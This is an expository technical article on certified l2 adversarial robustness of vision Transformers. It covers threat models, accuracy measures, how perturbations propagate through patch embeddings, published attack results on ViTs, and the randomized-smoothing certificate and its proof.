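# Certified robustness of vision Transformers to l2 perturbations

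## Attacks, certificates and certified robust accuracy

An image classifier maps an image's pixel values to one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "teapot". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and a very small, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can usually make such a network return a wrong label. Research on certified robustness tries to find, for a given image, a distance within which it can prove that no change to the pixels alters the label. A vision Transformer (ViT) is a classifier that cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and processes the tokens together.

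*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of these proofs, traces the subject to two discoveries. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker can evade a trained classifier by solving a minimisation problem over its inputs. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, and coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that looks legitimate to a person but misleads the network. The weakness has persisted through several changes of architecture. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous driving and robotics among the applications at risk. An "attack" can also be a disturbance that nobody intends. Random noise rarely produces an adversarial example, but the size of the smallest disturbance that breaks a system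 is a fair measure of its reliability.

### The l2 threat model

Write an image as a vector x of d numbers between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. The network computes a score F_j(x) for each class j, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score:

f(x) = argmax_j F_j(x).

An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ, of the same length as x and small in some stated sense, for which f(x + δ) differs from the true label y. The l2 norm measures its size as ordinary Euclidean length:

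‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and may do. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified defences, describes the usual one. The attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights, and may add to an image x any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, where ε is the radius. The attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label. A proof that covers every such δ holds however the attacker finds δ, so assuming full knowledge makes the proof no harder. Some inputs x + δ have pixel values outside the range 0 to 1 and correspond to no real image, but a proof that also covers them is still valid and is stronger than necessary.

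The l2 norm is chosen more for mathematical reasons than because attackers favor it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if one knows only how often a network returns each class under Gaussian noise, the perturbations one can prove harmless form exactly an l2 ball. Bounds that multiply the spectral norms of a network's weight matrices also apply most naturally to l2 perturbations, and Li and colleagues found that such general bounds gave useful certificates against l2 attackers only.

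### How large the usual radii are

Papers often use radii of 36/255 (about 0.141), 0.5 and 1. Pixel values usually come in 256 grey levels, so the smallest change an ordinary image file can hold is 1/255. For each radius, the table shows how many grey levels each altered value changes by when the change is spread equally over different numbers of the d values.

| l2 radius | One value | 100 values | Every value of a 32×32 colour image | Every value of a 224×224 colour image |
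|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 36 | 3.6 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 127.5 | 12.8 | 2.3 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 255 | 25.5 | 4.6 | 0.66 |

An attacker with radius 1 can thus turn one colour value from black to full brightness, or shift a thousand values by 8 levels each. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, the same perturbation changes each value by less than one grey level. These changes are small, but undefended networks fail at much smaller ones. Brau and colleagues plot the region around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary 56-layer residual network changed its classification at a distance of about 0.07 from that image, half the smallest radius in the table.

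The odd figure of 36/255 has a history. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, had results for the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and wanted an l2 ball of roughly equal volume. They used the conversion

ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε_∞.

For CIFAR-10 they started from ε_∞ = 2/255. The formula gives 36/255 if d is the number of pixels (1,024), but would have given about 62/255 if d were the number of colour values (3,072). The radius 1.58, common for the handwritten digits of MNIST, comes from the same formula with d = 784 and ε_∞ = 0.1. So 36/255 is a convention that later authors kept for comparison, and it was not derived from what people can see.

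The distance between images with different labels limits how large ε can sensibly be. If two such images are less than 2ε apart, some point lies within ε of both, so no classifier can be correct throughout both balls of radius ε. Wong and colleagues checked this for MNIST, where images of different digits are at least 3.24 apart, just over twice the radius of 1.58.

Readers who know robustness figures for the l-infinity norm need to convert with care. If an attacker may change every value by up to a, the l2 norm of the perturbation can reach a√d. For a 224×224 colour image and the customary a = 8/255,

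√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2.

By comparing norms alone, an l2 certificate would need a radius of 12.2 to cover the l-infinity attacker at 8/255. For an image with d values, an l2 radius ε covers every perturbation that changes no value by more than ε/√d. A radius of 1 at this resolution protects against uniform changes of up to 0.66 grey levels, far short of the attacker's 8. An l-infinity certificate at 8/255 does not imply l2 robustness at 0.5, since the l2 attacker can put the whole budget into one value and change it by half its range. On CIFAR-10, √d is only about 55, and the same l-infinity attacker reaches an l2 norm of 1.74.

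Researchers who test defences with attacks often allow larger perturbations than researchers who prove guarantees. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) used an l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which concerns attackers who can see only a model's output scores, used 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues point out that certifying a fixed l2 radius is a weaker result at 224×224 than at 56×56, because more noise can be added to a high-resolution image before its content disappears.

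### What the threat model leaves out

A small rotation moves almost every edge in an image, so the l2 norm of the change can be far above any radius in the table even though a person would hardly notice it. Li and colleagues list further threats outside the l2 ball: perturbations produced by a generative model, shifts of the whole input distribution, and attacks on the training data that plant a backdoor. Some of these have their own proofs, often adapted from the l2 case. Wong and colleagues said that describing the perturbations a network *should* resist is one of the major challenges of the field, and an l2 ball is at best a crude description of them.

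Adversarial patches, which are distinct from the input patches a ViT cuts an image into, contrast most sharply with l2 perturbations. An adversarial patch is a small connected region, like a sticker on a road sign, where the attacker may set the pixels to anything. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) replaced one of the 196 input patches of a small ViT and changed its answer on 61.5% of images, against 30.6% for a convolutional network of similar size and training. Such a patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, so its l2 norm can reach √768 ≈ 27.7, far beyond an l2 certificate of radius 1. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a proof based on counting votes instead. A ViT classifies many copies of the image, each masked except for one vertical strip of width b, and each copy's result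 counts as one vote. A square patch of side m can touch at most Δ = m + b − 1 of the strips. Each touched strip can move one vote from the winner to a rival, so the result stands if the winner leads by more than 2Δ votes. With strips 19 pixels wide, the paper's ViT-Base model classified 69.3% of ImageNet test images correctly and had certificates for 38.3% against patches covering 2% of the pixels. This proof does not work against an l2 attacker, who can alter every strip slightly and so might change every vote. Because the two kinds of certificate cover different attacks, their percentages are not comparable.

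### Certificates and four kinds of accuracy

A certificate for the classifier f at the image x is a number C(x) for which someone has proved that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ C(x).

Let R(x) be the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction at x. R(x) is usually unknown. A valid certificate never exceeds R(x) and may be far below it.

For a test set of n images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, four measures follow, each a share of the n images:

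- **Clean accuracy:** images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ.
- **Robust accuracy at ε:** images with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.
- **Empirical robust accuracy at ε:** images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ + aᵢ) = yᵢ, where aᵢ is the perturbation that a particular attack produced for xᵢ, with ‖aᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε.
- **Certified robust accuracy at ε:** images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(xᵢ) ≥ ε.

On any one test set they obey a fixed order:

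certified ≤ robust ≤ empirical ≤ clean.

If an image counts towards certified accuracy, the classifier labels it correctly and, by the definition of a certificate, no δ of norm up to ε changes that label, so the image also counts towards robust accuracy. If an image counts towards robust accuracy, its label stays correct under every allowed perturbation, including the attack's aᵢ, so the image survives the attack. This last step holds because an image that the classifier gets wrong before the attack cannot count as a survivor.

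The first inequality holds only if the certificate is sound, and programming or rounding errors can make it unsound. For methods that rely on random sampling, the inequality also holds only with high probability.

The same order holds for scores. Let c = f(x), and let the margin at x + δ be F_c(x + δ) minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction is stable within ε exactly when the minimum margin over the ball is positive. An attack evaluates the margin only at the points it tries, so the lowest value it finds is an upper bound on this minimum. A proof computes a lower bound. If the lower bound is positive, the image has a certificate, and if the attack finds a negative margin, the image has a counterexample. If neither happens, it remains unknown whether the prediction is stable.

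Many images can fall in that gap. Deciding exactly whether a prediction is stable is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, a result that Brau and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues. Li and colleagues add that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that an exact method would certify. Practical methods for large networks are therefore incomplete, meaning that they either prove stability or return no verdict. A missing verdict may mean that the prediction is fragile or only that the proof is too loose.

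Empirical figures, by contrast, overestimate robust accuracy when attacks miss adversarial examples. Cohen and colleagues recount how stronger attackers broke many heuristic defences that had looked robust when first published, which explains the interest in proofs. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) tested a new l2 attack on networks trained to be provably robust. In most cases, the new attack gave a lower measured accuracy than established attacks, which had therefore overestimated the networks' robustness.

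Even without an attack, a network's certified and clean accuracy give lower and upper bounds on its robust accuracy. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) describes a patch-based network that moves information between patches by shifting channels instead of by attention. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, its clean accuracy was 36.2% and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 28.1%, so its robust accuracy at that radius lies between these two figures. Most of its errors are not caused by perturbations, since it mislabels nearly two thirds of the unperturbed images.

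### A test set of ten images

The table uses invented data to show how the measures arise. For each image, it lists whether the classifier is right, the certificate C, the true radius R (which would be unknown in a real study), and the norm A of the smallest perturbation an attack found that changed the classifier's answer.

| Image | Correct? | C | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.20 | 1.90 | 2.10 |
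| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 4 | yes | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | yes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 6 | yes | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | yes | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 8 | yes | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 9 | no | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 10 | no | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

To find the certified accuracy at 0.5, count the images that are correct and have C of at least 0.5. Images 1 to 4 qualify, which makes 40%. Images 1 to 5 have a true radius above 0.5, so robust accuracy is 50%. The attack needs more than 0.5 to defeat images 1 to 6, so empirical accuracy is 60%. The same count at other radii gives:

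| ε | Certified | Robust | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 36/255 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

At ε = 0, all three columns equal the clean accuracy of 80%. They can never rise as ε grows, because an image that fails at one radius fails at every larger one. A percentage is therefore meaningless without its radius, because this classifier's certified accuracy is 60% at one radius in the table and 10% at another.

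Image 9 has the second-largest certificate in the set but never counts towards certified robust accuracy because it is misclassified. Suppose it shows a wolf and the classifier labels it "husky". The certificate guarantees that the label remains "husky" for every perturbation up to 0.90, so the error is as well protected as a correct answer would be. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and that proving correctness would require the true label at the moment of use. Certified robust accuracy relies on true labels, which are available for a test set but not for a new photograph.

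A certificate is still useful to someone using the classifier in the field. Suppose the camera delivers an image x′ that an attacker may have altered by up to ε. If the certificate computed at x′ is at least ε, the classifier would have given the unaltered image the same label, because that image lies within ε of x′. The attacker may have chosen x′ so that the certificate is below ε, but the user can see this and decline to rely on the label.

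### Where the proofs come from

Adversarial training, the best-known defence, feeds a network perturbed images during training. It can raise robust accuracy a good deal, but it supplies no C(x). Four families of proof do so for vision Transformers and their relatives:

- **Voting under Gaussian noise**, or randomized smoothing, runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the image and converts the winner's share of the votes into a radius, which holds with a chosen confidence such as 99.9%.
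- **Noise after the patch embedding**, the construction that Yan and colleagues study, bounds how far the first linear layer can stretch a pixel perturbation, adds noise to the resulting tokens, and derives stability from the mathematics of differential privacy.
- **Lipschitz-bounded networks** have scores that cannot change faster than a known constant times the distance moved in pixel space, so a single run of the network yields a certificate in proportion to the margin.
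- **Verification** takes a network that someone has already trained, together with one image and a radius, and computes limits on the scores that any perturbation in the ball could produce.

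## How an l2 perturbation passes from pixels to patch tokens

A certificate covers perturbations to pixels, but a vision Transformer does nearly all of its computation on tokens. The patch embedding turns pixels into tokens by applying the same linear map to every patch, so it is easy to calculate the most that an l2 perturbation of a given size can change the tokens. The effect of the later layers is much harder to bound.

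### The steps from image to label

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the ViT, which applies the Transformer, a network developed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Image patches take the place of words. The sizes below are for ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with patches of 16×16 pixels, and a colour image of 224×224 pixels.

1. The network cuts the image into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all, which neither overlap nor leave gaps.
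2. It writes out the values of patch i as a row vector xⁱ with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 entries.
3. It multiplies every such vector by the same learned matrix E, the patch embedding, and obtains the token xⁱE. E has 768 rows and D columns, where D is the length of a token. In ViT-B/16, D also happens to be 768.
4. It puts one more learned vector c, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This vector starts out the same for every image, and the network later computes the class scores from it.
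5. It adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors.

The result is a table z₀ with 197 rows and 768 columns:

z₀ = [c; x¹E; x²E; …; x¹⁹⁶E] + E_pos.

In code, the first three steps are usually a single convolution whose 16×16 window moves 16 pixels at a time. Without the position embeddings, the network would have no information about where in the image a patch came from. Yet in a test with five labelled ImageNet examples per class, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that removing them lowered accuracy only from 64.2% to 61.4%.

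The sequence then passes through 12 blocks of the same form, each with its own weights. A block has a self-attention layer (MSA) and a feed-forward layer (MLP):

z′ₗ = MSA(LN(zₗ₋₁)) + zₗ₋₁

zₗ = MLP(LN(z′ₗ)) + z′ₗ

Layer normalisation (LN) shifts and rescales each token so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It expands the token from 768 to 3,072 entries, applies a smooth variant of ReLU, and reduces it to 768 again. The attention and feed-forward layers each add their output to their input, so the original token is kept as one term of the sum.

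Self-attention is the only step in a block that moves information between patches. For an input z, one attention "head" computes

[q, k, v] = z U_qkv

A = softmax(q kᵀ / √D_h)

SA(z) = A v.

The learned matrix U_qkv maps each token to a query q, a key k and a value v, each with D_h entries. ViT-B/16 has 12 heads, so D_h = 768/12 = 64. The product q kᵀ compares every query with every key, and the softmax function turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights form a 197×197 matrix A, where A_ij is the weight of token j in the new version of token i. Each head uses them to output a weighted average of the values for each token. MSA runs the 12 heads in parallel, joins their outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix. After the last block, a final layer normalisation and a linear layer turn the class token into the scores F_j(x).

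### A bound on how far the tokens move

Cut the perturbation δ into pieces δ¹, …, δ¹⁹⁶ in the same way as the image. Each pixel value belongs to exactly one patch, so the squares in ‖δ‖₂² merely regroup:

‖δ‖₂² = ‖δ¹‖₂² + ‖δ²‖₂² + … + ‖δ¹⁹⁶‖₂².

The perturbed image has (xⁱ + δⁱ)E plus a position embedding where the original has xⁱE plus the same position embedding. Subtracting one from the other leaves δⁱE. Position embeddings cancel, as does the class token, because neither depends on the image. The spectral norm ‖E‖₂ is the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector, so ‖δⁱE‖₂ ≤ ‖E‖₂ ‖δⁱ‖₂ for every patch. Squaring and adding over the patches gives

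Σᵢ ‖δⁱE‖₂² ≤ ‖E‖₂² Σᵢ ‖δⁱ‖₂² = ‖E‖₂² ‖δ‖₂²,

and therefore, for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε,

‖z₀(x + δ) − z₀(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖E‖₂ ε.

The norm on the left treats the whole token sequence as one long vector. The bound does not depend on the number of patches. The two sides are equal if every δⁱ points in the direction that E stretches most, however the attacker divides the budget among the patches, so the map from pixels to tokens has a Lipschitz constant of exactly ‖E‖₂. If training holds this constant at 1, a radius proved for the token sequence is also valid for the pixels, which is why Yan and colleagues chose to add noise at this point in the network.

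A small spectral norm of E is not evidence of robustness, because the layer normalisation in the first block rescales each token to a standard spread. If the tokens are small, this magnifies the perturbation along with them. In one network that Yan and colleagues trained with a limit on a different norm of E, the spectral norm was 0.290, so a pixel perturbation of 0.5 could move the tokens by at most 0.145 before this rescaling.

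The bound also describes only the worst direction. In DeiT-S/16, a small ViT, E maps the 768 pixel values of each patch to a token of length 384, so at least 384 independent directions in each patch leave the token unchanged. Over the whole image, these make up at least half of the 150,528 dimensions of pixel space. Part of the norm of Gaussian noise lies in these directions and has no effect on the tokens, but an attacker who knows E can avoid them.

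The class token reaches the first block unperturbed, so a pixel change can affect it only through attention. Let A_j and v_j be the weights and values that one head uses for the class token on the original image, and A′_j and v′_j those on the perturbed image. The head's output for the class token changes by

Σⱼ A′_j (v′_j − v_j) + Σⱼ (A′_j − A_j) v_j.

The first sum is a weighted average of the changes in the values, so it cannot exceed the largest change. The second sum comes from attention shifting between patches and grows with the size of the values, which is why standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

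### When patches overlap

Some designs move the patch window by fewer pixels than its width, so that neighbouring patches share pixels. If patches are P pixels wide and the window moves s pixels at a time, one pixel can lie in up to ⌈P/s⌉² patches, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The squared patch norms then count the pixel that many times:

Σᵢ ‖δⁱ‖₂² ≤ ⌈P/s⌉² ‖δ‖₂²,

and the bound on the tokens becomes ⌈P/s⌉ ‖E‖₂ ε. For P = 16 and s = 8, most pixels lie in four patches and the bound doubles.

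Brightening the whole image evenly comes close to this limit if E stretches a uniform change of all 768 values in a patch more than any other change. With s = 8, a 224×224 image has 27 × 27 = 729 patches, so the tokens move by √(729 × 768 / 150,528) ≈ 1.93 times ‖E‖₂ε. The factor is just below 2 because pixels near the border lie in fewer patches.

Other designs process the image before they form the final tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built a hybrid that takes its patches from the output of a convolutional network. T2T-ViT, a later variant, repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens into one before the main blocks. In both, the perturbation passes through several nonlinear layers, so ‖E‖₂ alone is not enough for a pixel-space bound, which has to include a Lipschitz constant for all of those layers.

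### One budget, spread out or concentrated

With ε = 0.5 and a 224×224 image split into 196 patches, an attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly changes each value by only 0.33 grey levels and gives each patch a perturbation norm of 0.5/√196 ≈ 0.036. An attacker who puts it all into one patch, spread evenly, changes each of that patch's 768 values by 0.5/√768 ≈ 0.018, or 4.6 grey levels, and leaves the other 195 patches unchanged. The table, which gives changes per value in grey levels, also covers the 384×384 images on which Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models and the 32×32 images with 4×4 patches that Yan and colleagues used.

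| Image and patch size | Patches | Norm in each patch, spread evenly | Change per value, spread evenly | Change per value, all in one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224, 16×16 | 196 | 0.036 | 0.33 | 4.6 |
| 384×384, 16×16 | 576 | 0.021 | 0.19 | 4.6 |
| 32×32, 4×4 | 64 | 0.063 | 2.3 | 18.4 |

Both attackers can move the full token sequence by the same distance, 0.5‖E‖₂. The first moves every token a little, and the second moves a single token 14 times as far. A proof about l2 perturbations has to cover both cases and every other way of dividing the perturbation among the tokens, but it doesn't have to let all tokens move far at once. A proof that let each of the 196 tokens move independently by up to 0.5‖E‖₂ would cover movements of the sequence up to √196 × 0.5‖E‖₂ = 7‖E‖₂. This is far more than the threat model requires, so the proof would fail on many images whose predictions are stable.

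### Which pixels the radius refers to

Most image classifiers normalise pixel values from the 0 to 1 scale before multiplying them by E. They subtract a mean m from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation s. The mean, like the position embeddings, cancels in the difference between the perturbed image and the original, but the division enlarges the perturbation. For ImageNet, s is usually 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. A perturbation of norm 0.5 on the original scale therefore grows to between 2.18 and 2.23 after normalisation, depending on the colours it changes. Yan and colleagues feed their networks raw values between 0 and 1 because they calibrate their noise on that scale.

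Resizing has a similar effect. People who apply a pretrained ViT to CIFAR-10 often enlarge the 32×32 images to 224×224. If the enlargement repeats pixels, each value becomes a 7×7 block of copies, so its square is counted 49 times in the squared norm, and the norm of any perturbation grows by a factor of √49 = 7. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, increases the norm by at most a factor of 7, and a uniform change reaches that maximum. The norm of a change to one pixel away from the border grows by a factor of only about 4.7, because the blending flattens the change. Shrinking an image has the opposite effect. Averaging 2×2 blocks of pixels at least halves the l2 norm of a perturbation.

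In all these cases, if a preprocessing step multiplies the norm of a perturbation by at most t, a certificate of radius R after the step implies a certificate of radius R/t before it. The table applies this rule to a certificate of radius 0.5.

| Preprocessing before the certificate | Factor t | Radius on the original pixels, scaled to [0,1] |
|---|---|---|
| Values rescaled to 0–255 | 255 | 0.002 |
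| Values rescaled to between −1 and 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet normalisation | 4.46 | 0.112 |
| 32×32 enlarged to 224×224 | 7 | 0.071 |
| The same enlargement, then ImageNet normalisation | 31.3 | 0.016 |

A certified radius must therefore be reported with its pixel space, meaning the resolution and the scale of pixel values used to measure the norm. Two CIFAR-10 papers can both report a radius of 0.5 and mean sizes that differ by a factor of 31. The conversion also works in only one direction, from the small image to the enlarged one. A certificate of radius R for the 32×32 image covers perturbations of the 224×224 image with norm up to 7R only if all 49 copies of each value change by the same amount. It does not cover an attacker who can alter the 224×224 image directly, changing one copy and leaving the rest.

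### l2 attacks on ViTs without a defence

The standard way to search for a harmful δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves the image in the direction that increases the network's loss fastest, then pulls it back to the surface of the ε-ball if it has left the ball. *How many perturbations break this model?* reports that a PGD attack with an l2 radius of 0.5 reduced the accuracy of a ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10, from 97% to 0%. The description of the test does not give the image resolution at which the radius was measured.

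The same attack at a radius of 1 on 224×224 ImageNet images reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from 87.8% to 0%. A ViT can keep some of its accuracy under attack if it is trained on adversarial examples. Yan and colleagues trained a very small ViT this way on CIFAR-10, and it had 52.3% empirical robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 75.8% clean accuracy.

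Experiments with l-infinity attacks also give upper limits on the l2 robustness of undefended ViTs on ImageNet. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked 1,000 test images with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. At 224×224, a perturbation with l-infinity norm at most a has l2 norm at most 388a, so a network that fails against an l-infinity attacker with limit a also fails against an l2 attacker with radius 388a. The percentages below are empirical robust accuracies, and each is an upper limit on the robust accuracy at the l2 radius in its column heading, apart from sampling error.

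| Network | Clean | a = 0.001 (l2 radius 0.39) | a = 0.003 (l2 radius 1.16) | a = 0.005 (l2 radius 1.94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 46.6% | 8.5% | 1.0% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1% | 12.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S/4 | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Swin is a Transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image. At an l2 radius just above 1, none of these networks can exceed about 9% robust accuracy. Their true robust accuracy under l2 attacks is probably lower, because the l-infinity attacker cannot concentrate the perturbation on the patches that matter most.

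Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked undefended networks with l2 perturbations. They ran PGD with radii from 0.5 to 5 on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly. At a radius of 2, PGD succeeded least often against T2T-ViT and TNT, two variants that process local detail before or alongside the main blocks. It succeeded more often against the plain ViTs, and more often still against the ResNet. They also ran the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation instead of using a fixed radius. It succeeded about equally often on all networks except ViT-L/16, where it succeeded somewhat less often, and it needed larger perturbations for the plain ViTs.

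These rankings rest on weak attacks. PGD took ten steps of length ε/10, which reach the edge of the ball only if every step points in the same direction, and the Carlini–Wagner attack also ran for only ten iterations. In the results of Shao and colleagues, a stronger attack reversed the order of two models. With a = 0.001, a 40-step PGD attack left Swin-S/4 at 40.0% and the ResNet at 28.2%, while AutoAttack left them at 7.9% and 13.2%.

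### Do ViTs resist attacks better than convolutional networks?

Shao and colleagues concluded from their measurements that ViTs are more robust than convolutional networks. In the table above, the three plain ViTs keep 40% to 48% accuracy at the smallest radius, compared with 13% for the ResNet and at most about 17% for any purely convolutional network in the study. More training data does not explain the gap, because the ViTs were pretrained on 14 million images, while a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million scored only 8.1%.

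Shao and colleagues proposed as a cause that ViTs depend less on fine, high-frequency patterns such as thin edges. To test this, they computed PGD perturbations and kept only part of their frequency content. With only the high frequencies and a = 0.01, ViT-B/16 retained 33.4% accuracy and the ResNet 3.3%. With only the low frequencies, the two were close, at 55.8% and 59.0%. The test is suggestive but doesn't measure worst-case accuracy, because the perturbations were computed without accounting for the filter. However, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey of how Transformers fail, reports that small changes to the phase of an image's frequency components, which determines where its edges lie, harmed ViT, DeiT and Swin more than ResNets.

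The main objection to Shao and colleagues' comparison is that the networks were trained differently. They took each network as its designers had published it, with its own data, augmentation and optimiser, arguing that a single recipe for all could favour one architecture. In 2021, as *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes it, Bai and colleagues instead compared DeiT-S with a ResNet-50 of similar capacity, using the same optimiser, training settings and augmentation for both. When the ResNet was trained with the Transformer's recipe, its robustness to PGD and AutoAttack became indistinguishable from the Transformer's. The Transformer kept an advantage on unusual images, such as corrupted or stylised photographs, but these had not been optimised to fool it, so the advantage is little evidence of robustness to the worst perturbation in an l2 ball.

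Recent work mostly agrees with Bai and colleagues. *In Transformer We Trust?* attributes many of the early claims to unfair comparisons between large, heavily pretrained Transformers and smaller convolutional networks, and says that ViTs are more fragile than convolutional networks during adversarial training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites Mo and colleagues (2022), who found that ViTs with standard training do not necessarily do better under attack. It also cites a regularisation method by Dingeto and Kim (2024) that made ViTs more robust than convolutional networks, so the right training can make ViTs more robust even though the architecture alone does not guarantee it.

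Whether a ViT or a ResNet is more robust can depend on the training objective. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared networks trained on ImageNet without labels and averaged their accuracy over several attacks. With the DINO training method, a ResNet-50 lost 55% of its clean accuracy and a ViT-B lost 42%. With MoCoV3, the ResNet-50 lost 46%, a ViT of similar size lost 61%, and a ViT-B lost 51%. The ViT-B has about four times as many parameters as the ResNet-50, which could explain its smaller loss with DINO, but it lost more with MoCoV3 despite being larger.

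Most of this evidence comes from l-infinity attacks. For l2, *How many perturbations break this model?* compares models in a way that works even when accuracy is zero. It picks a random point on the surface of the ball of radius 0.5 and measures the angle between that point and the nearest perturbation that succeeds. The average angle was 0.183 radians, about 10 degrees, for the ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 and 0.180 for an undefended ResNet-18. Adversarially trained convolutional networks reached 0.5 to 0.6. By this measure, training mattered far more at a radius of 0.5 than the choice between the two architectures.

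## Certifying a classifier by voting under Gaussian noise

Bounding a trained ViT's response to every small perturbation would require following the perturbation through 12 blocks of attention. Randomized smoothing avoids this by replacing the network's single answer with a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Lecuyer and colleagues used differential privacy to prove the first guarantee for such a vote, and Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone. *Position* (2025) argues that certificates do not yet make a model secure, but it rates Cohen and colleagues' worst-case analysis as the best-performing of the smoothing proofs.

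### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let η be a noise vector whose d entries are independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy:

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + η) = c).

Let p_A be the probability of the winning class A and p_B that of the runner-up B. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Cohen and colleagues proved that g(x + δ) = A for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

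R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

All classes other than A share a probability of 1 − p_A, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Putting this limit in place of p_B gives a simpler radius, which is never larger than the first:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

It is positive only if A gets more than half of the votes. Both formulas still hold if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B.

The certificate applies only to g's predictions, so it does not cover a single run of f on the clean image. The radius is measured on the pixel values that receive the noise. Any normalisation or enlargement after the noise counts as part of f, so the radius needs no conversion.

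### Why the radius holds

A perturbation δ moves the centre of the Gaussian from x to x + δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap heavily, so the vote shares cannot change much. The proof covers the worst case among all classifiers that have the same vote shares as f at x.

1. The region where f returns A has probability p_A under the original cloud. Its probability under the moved cloud is smallest if it consists of the points where the moved density is lowest relative to the original one. Exchanging any of these points for others with a higher ratio would raise the moved probability without changing the original. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests.
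2. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, the ratio at a point z is exp(δᵀz/σ² + constant). It depends only on how far z lies along the direction of δ, so the worst region is a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. A half-space with probability p_A has its boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the centre moves by ‖δ‖₂ towards the boundary, the probability of A is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
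4. By the same argument, the probability of B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ).
5. A keeps its lead as long as the bound in step 3 exceeds the bound in step 4, which happens exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < R.

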